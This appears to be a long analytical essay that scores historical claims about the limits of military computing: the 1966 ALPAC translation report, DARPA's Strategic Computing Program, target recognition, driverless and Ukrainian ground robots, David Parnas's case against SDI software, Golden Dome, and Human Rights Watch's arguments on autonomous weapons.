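In 1966, a year after Dreyfus's paper, a committee advising the Pentagon made a more modest claim about translation, one of his examples. The members accepted that computers might translate well one day, but saw no foreseeable prospect of it. Officials probably hear this kind of claim more often than claims that something is impossible in principle. It is also harder to judge as right or wrong, because "foreseeable" describes what the speaker can see as well as what machines will do.

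### Two meanings of "no foreseeable prospect"

An adviser who sees no foreseeable prospect of a machine may mean that they cannot see how anyone would build it, which describes current knowledge, or that nobody will build it for a long time, which is a forecast. The forecast needs stronger evidence, because someone may soon build a machine even if the adviser cannot see how.

A statement about current knowledge is right or wrong on the day the adviser makes it. A success ten years later shows that it was wrong only if the adviser overlooked something that others could already see. A forecast is wrong if a machine does the task within the period the forecast covers. Advisers who say "foreseeable" seldom specify a period, but it seems fair to use the period of the decision they are advising on. For a panel asked about a five-year research budget, that is about five years.

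Officials usually need a forecast, but their advisers often have evidence only about what is currently known. That evidence goes out of date as people learn more, so someone has to recheck it every few years.

### The translation report of 1966

After funding research on machine translation for about ten years, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked for outside advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn source text into useful target text, with no human translating or editing.

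By that definition the Air Force did not have machine translation, although its Foreign Technology Division ran a computer that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day into rough English. Human editors then corrected the output. The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A third left the reader to choose between possible meanings, as in an experiment that used the seeds of an "onion/bow".

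The committee also had measurements from the American Institutes for Research, which had compared people reading the Air Force's machine translations with people reading human translations of the same documents. In physics, readers of the unedited machine translations were 21 per cent slower and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Readers of the edited versions were still 11 per cent slower, and their comprehension was 13 per cent lower.

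The Air Force's machine translation did not save time either. The average document took 109 days to come back, mainly because it had to wait for editing and page assembly. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that used freelance translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. It charged $16 per thousand English words, while the Air Force's edited machine translation cost $36 per thousand Russian words. There was no shortage of translators, as the service had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

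Raw output was cheaper to produce, but it cost readers time. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee assumed that people took twice as long to read it, and worked out that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The reasoning can be written as a formula:

break-even number of readers = (cost of human translation − cost of raw machine output) ÷ cost of each reader's extra time

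With fewer than 20 readers, the raw output is cheaper, provided they can understand it. If better software halves the extra reading time, the break-even number doubles to 40, and if it eliminates the extra time, raw output is cheaper for any number of readers. The committee's argument about cost therefore depended on the quality of the output and was bound to weaken as that quality improved.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", which was a statement about what was known at the time. It also forecast that a sudden or quick success was "very unlikely". It quoted Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

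The members wanted the government to fund computational linguistics as a science, and they did not ask it to stop the research. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. They also wrote that they might have felt differently about translation if there had been a pressing need for it. Their advice was therefore based on both the lack of a foreseeable prospect and the lack of a pressing need.

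Readers remembered only the first of these. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless, but he adds that people can exaggerate its effect. Government money for the much-criticised Georgetown University project had stopped in 1963, and several other projects had closed before the committee reported. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

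### How long the claim about translation lasted

Whether ALPAC's claim held up depends on what "useful" meant. In 1970 the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division adopted SYSTRAN, a program by Peter Toma. One of the four samples that ALPAC had printed came from Toma's company, and Hutchins thinks a forerunner of SYSTRAN produced it. If "useful" means rough English that lets an analyst decide which Russian papers deserve a proper translation, the claim held for a few years at most, and the raw output of 1964 arguably met that standard already.

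But the committee had also described the practical goal of the research as English "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". By that standard, the claim held for about half a century. In 1985 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman, critics of a later Pentagon computing programme, wrote that fully automatic translation "still eludes us". Progress came from having computers learn from large collections of human translations, a method the committee did not consider. Researchers at IBM began doing this in the late 1980s, and neural networks did it much better in the 2010s.

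The claim accurately described what was known in 1966. Nobody then had the computers or the collections of text that the successful method needed. The forecast that success would not come quickly was also right. The committee did not write that machine translation would never work, and anyone who drew that conclusion from the report was wrong. The cut in funding may have delayed success somewhat, but it cannot explain a wait of fifty years, because companies and other governments kept trying.

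Armed forces and intelligence agencies now routinely use translation software to sort through far more foreign text and speech than their linguists could get through. People still tend to check the passages on which an important decision depends. ALPAC heard that intelligence agencies lacked the analysts to read any more translations, but that objection is also weaker now that software can summarise documents as well as translate them.

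### The Strategic Computing Program

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, made the opposite kind of claim. In DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), it proposed to spend about $600 million in five years on a new generation of "machine intelligence". To show Congress and the armed services what they would get, the agency described three applications:

- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that could, for example, cross up to 50 kilometres of country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, then identify targets and report them.
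- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would take spoken orders, watch the aircraft's systems and help with tactics.
- For the Navy, a battle management system that would guess at the enemy's intentions, propose plans and predict their results.

All three relied on expert systems, which are programs built from human specialists' rules. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100 a second. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the day performed 30 to 40 million. The agency was therefore counting on a computer 250 to 3,300 times as fast and small enough to fit in the vehicle.

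The best-known critique came from Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and Computers and People reprinted it in 1985. They objected to giving computers critical decisions in war, where unanticipated events matter most, though they did not deny that DARPA could build the vehicle. People handle such events with common sense, which draws on a huge and unpredictable range of experience. Someone giving a friend directions to their house, for example, does not need to mention fallen trees or flat tyres. The critics thought this range of experience made common sense very hard to write down as rules, and judged that expert systems had less of it than a small child. Their strongest claim was that in some crises neither computers nor humans could decide reliably. This claim about trust also came up in the dispute over missile defence software.

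Some specialists had doubts about how much the vehicle could do and how soon. According to a history by the Good Science Project, Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications at DARPA, asked experienced vision researchers what the vehicle could do and by when. He found their answers too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who ran DARPA's vision research, still considered the vehicle "a real stretch".

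### What the programme delivered

The vehicle began well. In May 1985 it followed about 1,000 metres of empty road in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. By 1986 it could drive at 20 kilometres an hour on a 10-kilometre track with some obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it drove across rough country on a route it had chosen from a map, steering around gullies, bushes and rocks.

Between demonstrations, engineers at Martin Marietta, the main contractor, found that a change in the light or the state of the road could make the vehicle behave quite differently from one day to the next. For one demonstration they used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a car park. The vision researcher Takeo Kanade complained that the programme was "too much demo-driven", with the contractor looking for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration.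 DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army had never asked for it, and one officer pointed out that it was huge, slow and painted white.

The pilot's associate got as far as a simulator. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack, but it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. Speed was the lesser problem, because everyone expected computers to get faster. By 1991 it was clear that the system could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where the aircraft would be after them, and the Air Force never put it into service.

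The Pacific Fleet did use the Navy's system. The developers installed it in a room near the fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the headquarters received, while experienced officers tested it and reported problems. By 1987 it had cut some planning tasks from fifteen hours to ninety minutes, and its first expert system was helping to monitor ships in the Pacific. The system still fell well short of the adviser on enemy intentions that DARPA had described.

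A sceptic in 1983 could have said that there was no foreseeable prospect of either a robot scout fit for battle or useful computer help for a naval staff. The sceptic would have been wrong about the naval staff within four years, but right about the scout for much longer than the ten years in which DARPA expected its new technology to emerge.

### Recognising targets

DARPA planned for the vehicle to identify targets, and engineers had also been promising this capability for missiles and aircraft. Automatic target recognition is software that finds and identifies military objects in camera or radar images. It has a long record of doing well in trials and then disappointing in the field.

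Target recognition was difficult because the same vehicle can look different in so many ways. Suppose that a program has to know 20 types of vehicle, each from 72 directions, 10 heights and 10 distances, in 10 combinations of weather, mud and camouflage. That makes 20 × 72 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 1.44 million views, not counting those in which the vehicle is partly hidden. Engineers could not write a rule for each view, and programs that matched images against stored templates failed on views that were missing from the set. An enemy also has good reason to create such views deliberately, using nets and decoys.

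Neural networks, which generalise from examples, largely solved the problem on controlled tests. In the 1990s DARPA and the Air Force collected radar images of Soviet-designed tanks and other vehicles, and the collection became a standard test. By 2016 neural networks could sort ten types of vehicle in it with about 99 per cent accuracy. But the training and test images came from the same collection and often showed the same vehicles from slightly different angles.

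Results under field conditions were much worse. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone and satellite images, did so about 60 per cent of the time. In snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then, and the best systems of late 2026 may do better. Still, the figures show that doubts about recognition in the field were justified some forty years after DARPA's plan.

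Armed forces now use such software anyway, generally for narrower jobs than the one DARPA described. The Cheongeom missile can lock on to a fixed target by itself. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forces landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July 2026, carrying a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting. Locking on to an object is much easier than identifying it, and telling a combatant from a civilian is harder still. The old doubt is best scored as partly overturned. It no longer holds for clear views of known equipment, but it held for bad weather until at least 2024.

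### Driverless vehicles after 2000

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The armed forces missed it completely. In 2015 the US Army had thousands of small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but no unmanned tanks or fighting vehicles in regular service.

That failure is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem. The act called for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank that a soldier steered by radio from a nearby truck would have counted. The Army could have built one without any advance in AI. It didn't, partly because its commanders saw little use for such vehicles and were fighting two wars with the vehicles they already had.

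DARPA held races for driverless vehicles to speed up the technology's development. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set off on a desert course of about 229 kilometres, for a prize of $1 million. None finished, and the best covered about 12 kilometres. In October 2005 five vehicles finished another desert course of about 212 kilometres. The winner, from Stanford University, took just under seven hours.

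Stanford's car learned as it drove, which let it handle the changes of light that had caused problems for the 1985 vehicle. Its lasers measured the ground a short distance ahead to find areas flat enough to drive on. The software recorded how those areas looked to the camera and searched for similar-looking ground beyond the lasers' range. When the light or the surface changed, the car had new examples almost at once. Earlier work with neural networks had already shown the value of learning on the road. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, published a network for steering a vehicle, and in 1995 a later system he designed did 98 per cent of the driving on a trip from Washington to San Diego.

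Even at the time, the 2004 race was weak evidence of a lasting limit. It was the first serious attempt, the teams were new, many of the failures had ordinary mechanical causes, and everyone was about to try again. An adviser who concluded from it that there was no foreseeable prospect of a vehicle finishing would have been proved wrong in nineteen months.

The 2005 race came close to the example in DARPA's 1983 plan. The winner went four times as far as in the example, at an average of about 30 kilometres an hour. But the organisers had given each team a file of closely spaced map coordinates to follow and had cleared the course of other traffic, and the vehicles did not face enemy fire.

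### Ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of driverless vehicles under fire. According to official figures in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), supply and evacuation missions by uncrewed ground vehicles rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August. In one regiment, according to Bidochko, the vehicles handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries. Combat is a small part of the work, at 2 per cent of the robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion.

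These figures count vehicles with nobody aboard, whether software or a distant soldier steers them. They show that ground robots are useful in war, but not how well the robots drive themselves. Bidochko lists mines, small-arms fire, rough terrain, small attack drones and broken communications among the common causes of loss. The last of these suggests that many robots still depend on an operator. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to rescue one soldier trapped near Russian positions, and the seventh brought him back. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took twelve hours to fetch a casualty from 12 kilometres away and survived a hit from a drone.

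Attacks by robots alone have had mixed results. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, in which ground robots broke into enemy lines and cleared the way for infantry. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukraine tried such an attack in November 2026 and that Russian drones defeated the robots. Drones hit Russian ground robots too, more than 500 of them in August alone according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026).

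The United States is further behind in using driverless vehicles. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* describes several American programmes that have yet to turn "ambition into operational capability". *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army renamed its Futures and Concepts Command "Futures and Autonomous Systems" in October 2026. The new name at least suggests that the Army no longer shares the indifference of the 1980s.

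### Demonstrations, fielding and enemies

A successful demonstration refutes the claim that a machine cannot do a task at all. It is much weaker evidence that an army will soon be able to rely on the machine, because the organisers choose the day, the route and often the examples. ALPAC saw this in translation, where a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable sentences than the systems of 1964 could produce from a real scientific article. Hutchins considers that comparison unfair to the later systems because the 1954 system was built for a small set of chosen sentences, but this is also why the demonstration had misled people. The Navy's planning system went from trial to use in about a year, most likely because its trial used real data in the place where officers would work with it.

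Armies also have to want driverless vehicles before they will field them. The US Army's lack of interest helped end the vehicle project of the 1980s, and it probably contributed as much as any technical problem to the failure to meet the 2015 goal. Sceptics who cite the absence of driverless military vehicles as proof of what AI cannot do may therefore be mistaking a lack of demand for a technical limit. Ukraine was short of soldiers and could not safely send trucks to its front line, so it used slow, vulnerable robots that a peacetime army would have rejected.

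Translation differs from the other cases mainly because no enemy is trying to defeat the software. Russian physicists were not writing their papers to confuse the Air Force's computer, so every improvement in the software lasted. An opponent who faces a target-recognition program or a supply robot will change the camouflage or send more drones, and earlier tests then no longer match the task. For this reason, doubts about whether machines can do a task in hostile conditions have outlasted doubts about the same task on a test range, by decades in the case of vehicles. An adviser who sees no foreseeable prospect of a machine doing a task should say whether that means on a test range or against an enemy. If an official hears only that the machine failed in a trial, he or she should ask how many people have seriously tried to make one work.

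## Claims that software could never be trusted: the missile defence debate of 1985

A defence against nuclear missiles has to work the first time it is used, against an enemy who has had years to plan how to defeat it. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its planners imagined satellites and ground stations that would detect Soviet missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the targets, all in about half an hour. People could not coordinate all this quickly enough, so the defence would depend on software.

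In May 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' experience with software for military aircraft, joined a Pentagon panel on SDI's computing. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays explaining why. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He defended this claim before a Senate subcommittee on 3 December.

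Each side questioned the other's motives, though this does not show whether the critics' argument was sound. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the critics were speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) wrote that they had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". Parnas said that his reasons were not political and that every member of the panel he had left stood to profit if SDI continued. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he also called SDI dangerous (Parnas, 1987).

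### The structure of the argument

Parnas began with a general difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that holds under 10 tonnes and under 30 tonnes will also hold under 20, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the structure. But a program can work for two inputs and fail for one in between. In 2007, for example, the computers on six American F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line for the first time.

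Engineers cannot avoid such surprises by testing every case. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, cited the example of a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. If each number can be positive or negative, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and testing them all at one pair a second would take 1.3 billion years. Programmers therefore test a sample of cases, release the program and correct the faults that users find.

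Parnas's argument can be set out in four lines:

1. People can trust a large program only after realistic tests or real use, with repairs along the way.
2. SDI's software could not have these before a nuclear war.
3. No other technique could supply the missing confidence.
4. So nobody could trust SDI's software.

Parnas supported his conclusion with six features of the planned software and with separate claims about artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof. The fairest way to assess an argument like this is to score each premise separately, then ask whether the conclusion still follows without those that failed. Some of Parnas's premises only made the job look harder, so his conclusion could be right even if they were wrong.

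### An unknown attack on a damaged network

The software would have to deal with missiles and decoys whose behaviour nobody could know before the battle. Programmers build assumptions about targets into their code, for example when they decide how often to sample a radar signal and what to discard as noise. An enemy could invalidate those assumptions by changing its missiles. In *Computing for SDI*, a set of drafts, McCarthy (1985) replied that the programs would have to adapt to such uncertainty, and that the enemy's decoys would also depend on software that was hard to debug.

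Later combat supported Parnas on this point. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the American Patriot system had hit six targets on a test range. In the war it missed at least 28 of 29 Iraqi Scud missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, though the Army disputed that count. A major reason was that the Scuds broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and flew in corkscrews. An improved Patriot stopped nine missiles out of nine in 2003, by the Army's count. Engineers can evidently learn to deal with an enemy's missiles, but in this case they learned from failures in combat.

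The network would also be under attack. Parnas had seen programs cope with broken parts only when the likely failures were predictable from experience, rare and independent of one another, when the system had spare capacity, and when a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold during a Soviet attack.

Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, answered Parnas at the Senate hearing. As Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Buchsbaum argued that the American telephone network was more reliable than its individual components, so a large system could compensate for errors. Parnas replied that the telephone network had been used for years and had no enemy trying to make it fail.

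The Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed with Parnas. It compared the telephone network with SDI on seven features that tend to make software dependable, such as heavy use, a predictable environment and failures that do little harm. The telephone network had all seven. SDI lacked five, and nobody could yet judge the other two, simple design and disciplined development. Parnas sat on the study's advisory panel, but so did people from defence companies. Even the telephone network was less robust than Buchsbaum suggested. In January 1990 a fault in newly updated software spread from one AT&T switching centre to more than a hundred others and disrupted long-distance calls for nine hours.

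### No rehearsal and no repairs

McCarthy thought engineers could simulate battles more stressful than a real attack. He also cited AT&T's new switching program, which he said had 50 million lines and had worked well from the start. But designers and maintainers of AT&T's switching systems told Congress that, in their experience, new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, and its software starts with about one error per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 50 million lines would start with some 50,000 errors.

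A simulation also includes only the enemy tactics its designers have thought of. SDI's managers replied that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence had entered service without complete system tests, and that SDI could also be tested adequately. But a study of their own, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, found gaps between the testing SDI needed and the technology it could expect to have.

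The best reply came from the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left. Its leader, Danny Cohen, told the Senate that adequate software was possible without any breakthrough. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the panel accepted that the defence could not be tested at full scale short of war. But it thought testing in parts might be enough if the designers divided the defence into groups of satellites that hardly depended on each other. Engineers could then test a few groups and infer how the rest would perform, as they already did with offensive missiles. The panel estimated that tight coordination between groups would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, so the defence could do without most of that coordination.

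This inference depends on whether the groups would fail independently. Suppose there are 100 groups and each has an 80 per cent chance of working. If their failures are independent, about 80 groups will work, and there is almost no chance that fewer than 60 will. If instead all 100 run the same program, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy has a decoy that defeats it, the average is still 80, but one time in five no group works. Tests on single groups cannot reveal this danger unless the testers have the decoy. The panel saw the problem and recommended a variety of designs, although it also wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes. At the hearing, Parnas said that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs too.

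Repairing the software was another difficulty. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and notes on debugging written on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war might be over in about an hour, leaving no time for such repairs.

The Patriot missile defence system shows how much software repairs can matter. Its designers expected crews to run it for a few hours at a time, but in 1991 crews ran it for days. Investigators for Congress found that its computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored each tenth as slightly too small a number. Each error was less than a ten-millionth of a second, but after 100 hours the clock was about a third of a second slow. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. On 25 February a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran. The corrected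 software arrived the next day.

AI systems can now find and correct many programming faults in minutes, which weakens Parnas's premise that nobody could debug the software during the battle. But a correction made then would be untested.

### Deadlines and size

Parnas also argued that the software would have to meet strict deadlines without anyone knowing in advance how many targets there would be or how many computers would survive. Engineers usually work out the heaviest possible load and build a schedule for it into the program. To deal with the uncertainty, the Eastport panel proposed using far more computing power than the job seemed to need. This proposal is much more convincing now, because a single chip does thousands of times as much arithmetic per second as any supercomputer of 1985. An attacker can still add decoys, but the extra calculations take little computing time.

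The last of the six features was size. An earlier Pentagon study had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million lines of code, and later estimates ranged from 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems. Programs that big are now ordinary, and the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 30 million lines. But Linux became dependable through decades of use and correction, as Parnas said large programs do.

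### Three proposed ways out

Parnas rejected three other ways for SDI's engineers to gain confidence in the software if they could not test it realistically. The Eastport panel agreed that none of the three would be sufficient by itself.

Parnas distinguished two meanings of artificial intelligence. The first was any use of computers for problems that had previously needed human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind, but each solution was specific to its problem. The second was rule-based programming, the method behind the expert systems of the Strategic Computing programme. He thought the experts' rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and that nobody could tell when a program built from them would fail. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so missile defence might have no expert to consult.

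Parnas was right about rule-based programs. Neural networks avoid part of his objection because they learn from examples rather than an expert's rules. But those examples must include the enemy's decoys, which the enemy will try to hide, and it is still hard to predict when a network will fail.

Automatic programming meant having a computer write a program from a description of what the program should do. Parnas said the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a more convenient language. He expected that if the description left out the method, the program would usually be hopelessly slow. That prediction has aged badly, since AI now writes much of the software that companies use, often from a few sentences of ordinary English. Parnas also objected that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy description of what SDI's software should do, a problem that a better programmer,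 human or machine, would not solve.

The third possibility was to prove mathematically that the software was correct. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and he found it "inconceivable" that anyone could give a convincing proof for even a small portion of SDI's software. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks step by step, so Parnas's worry about errors in proofs that nobody reads has much less force.

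However, this kind of proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong about the enemy. McCarthy himself wrote in his drafts that engineers would need a program that simulated the environment before they could apply proof techniques to SDI. The proof would then be about the simulation, and the Soviet Union could attack in a way the simulation did not include.

### The scores

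| Claim | Score in 2026 | Can better AI remove the difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and decoys are unknown before battle | Correct for new enemy weapons | Partly, by adapting faster |
| The network is under attack | Correct | Partly, by rerouting work |
| No realistic test is possible | Correct, and Eastport agreed | No |
| There is no time for repairs | Weakened | Yes, but the repairs would be untested |
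| Deadlines are strict and the load unknown | Weakened by faster computers | Partly |
| The size is unprecedented | Overturned | Yes |
| AI will not make the software trustworthy | Correct for rule-based programs, untested for neural networks | Unknown |
| Automatic programming will not help much | Overturned for ordinary software, untested for missile defence | Yes, except for the specification |
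| Nobody can prove even a small part correct | Overturned for small components | Yes, except for the specification |
| Nobody could trust the whole system | Untested | Not without a realistic test |

The main claim is untested because, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, nobody ever built SDI. The program's end does not vindicate Parnas, since SDI also had problems with its weapons and costs, and the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, defined as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, in the first real battle. SDI's managers and the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this expert judgement.

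McCarthy was right that no law of computer science ruled the system out, but Parnas's main claim was that nobody would have good grounds for confidence in the software. McCarthy also noted that SDI's requirements were completely unknown. He took this as a reason not to predict failure, while Parnas considered it one of the reasons nobody could trust the software.

The two men also used different standards. Parnas judged the software by Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which requires almost perfect performance. If an enemy launches 5,000 warheads and the defence stops 90 per cent of them, 500 still arrive. McCarthy wrote that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack, and SDI's managers had adopted a similar aim by 1988. A defence that its owner doubts might still deter, because the attacker cannot count on it to fail, but the owner could not safely give up its own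 missiles. Parnas's argument is therefore strong against Reagan's goal but much weaker against the goal of deterrence.

### Golden Dome

In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile shield for the United States. Trump said it would complete "the job that President Reagan started", according to Barnes in *A Former ‘Star Wars’ Engineer Weighs In on the ‘Golden Dome’*. The name comes from Israel's Iron Dome, which has shot down many rockets and missiles. But Iron Dome's engineers have had years of real attacks to learn from, which engineers building a defence against nuclear war would not have.

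Several of Parnas's concerns have returned with the new programme, Golden Dome. In 1985 he had said that nobody could write a reliable specification. In SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025), Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton said that the requirements were still undefined. Frigm (2026), in *Golden Dome will fail without software-defined warfare*, argues that the shield's success depends on software that its operators can integrate, test and adapt. This industry view treats the software as an engineering task, whereas Parnas thought the task impossible.

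Golden Dome's testing is also in dispute. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut back the Pentagon's independent testing office partly because it planned to oversee the programme's tests. According to Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?*, the programme is also exempt from the usual "fly before you buy" rules. Even so, the first large tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Such tests can find many faults, but they cannot show how the software would handle an attack its designers had not foreseen. If AI cannot remove that limit, weakening independent testing seems a poor way to save time.

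Biltgen also called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that a "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios. Experience with the Patriot is a reason for caution. In March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

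## Claims that autonomous weapons cannot obey the laws of war

A Patriot battery once shot down a British jet after mistaking it for a missile. Human Rights Watch warned in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that autonomous weapons would make similar mistakes about people. Steve Goose, who ran its arms division, recalled in the journal *Ethik und Militär* in 2014 that virtually no government had spoken publicly about the subject before the report. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to discuss it.

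### The argument in *Losing Humanity*

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Attacks must satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality.
2. When fighters wear no uniform, a machine's sensors cannot tell them from civilians.
3. People tell them apart by judging intentions, which a machine without emotions cannot do.
4. Nobody can program a machine to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive.
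5. So fully autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war, and states should ban them in advance.

Human Rights Watch illustrated the second and third steps with an example adapted from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two people with guns.

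To interpret this scene correctly, a machine would have to perceive that the guns are toys and understand the mother's intention in running. If a real gunman stood behind the family, the machine would also have to judge whether attacking him justified the danger to them. It could do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so each claim needs its own score.

In its report, Human Rights Watch argued that weighing lives against military advantage takes human judgement, and that programmers could not prepare for every situation in which a weapon would have to do it. It gave the hypothetical example of an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go, a school bus may appear, and the value of killing the leader changes with the course of the war.

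These claims come close to ruling out compliance in principle. The report said that no technological fix could give a weapon the necessary understanding of people, and that even a machine with human-like cognition would lack it. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) was more cautious, saying it was "likely" that the weapons would never comply "reliably". The later claim is more plausible but harder to assess, because Human Rights Watch did not say how reliable a weapon would have to be.

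### Noel Sharkey's warnings

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, reviewed the technical side of the 2012 report. He had been warning the public about autonomous weapons since 2007 and chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars. He told Human Rights Watch that AI matching human intelligence would remain science fiction "at least for the next 100 years or maybe always". The report defined such AI as having the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, and a century now looks like much too long an estimate for that.

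Sharkey's warnings about sensors have held up better. The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems* (2023), a transcript of evidence, records several. One concerned a device that located snipers by sound and could turn and shoot at them. Ricochets set it off, and it might have fired at friendly soldiers who were shooting back at the sniper, so nobody deployed it. Sharkey also pointed out that radar-homing weapons are built on the assumption that the radar they target belongs to an air-defence battery, although an enemy could put a radar on a hospital roof.

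In both cases the weapon detects something that only roughly indicates a lawful target. Better software can't fully solve this problem if the weapon's only sensor is a radar receiver, because the signal does not show what is underneath the antenna.

Richard Moyes, who coordinated Stop Killer Robots, said at the same hearing that whether an attacker may legally target a person depends on the context, and that carrying a gun is not enough. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a program that made the mistake of relying on the gun alone. It labelled anyone holding a gun a "probable terrorist" and anyone without one a civilian. It would probably have labelled the children with toy guns and an armed farmer guarding his goats as terrorists.

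Other witnesses told the Lords that AI could not assess the context of combat and would probably never be able to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. Like the 2014 report, they left room for doubt but gave no date.

### Emotion, and Arkin's ethical governor

Human Rights Watch based its claim about emotion on a remark by Guarini and Bello that a system without emotions could not predict other people's emotions or actions "based on its own states". That is true, but it doesn't rule out other ways of predicting them. A soldier may understand a frightened mother by imagining what she feels. A machine could learn from examples how frightened parents behave, much as a doctor can recognise a heart attack without having had one.

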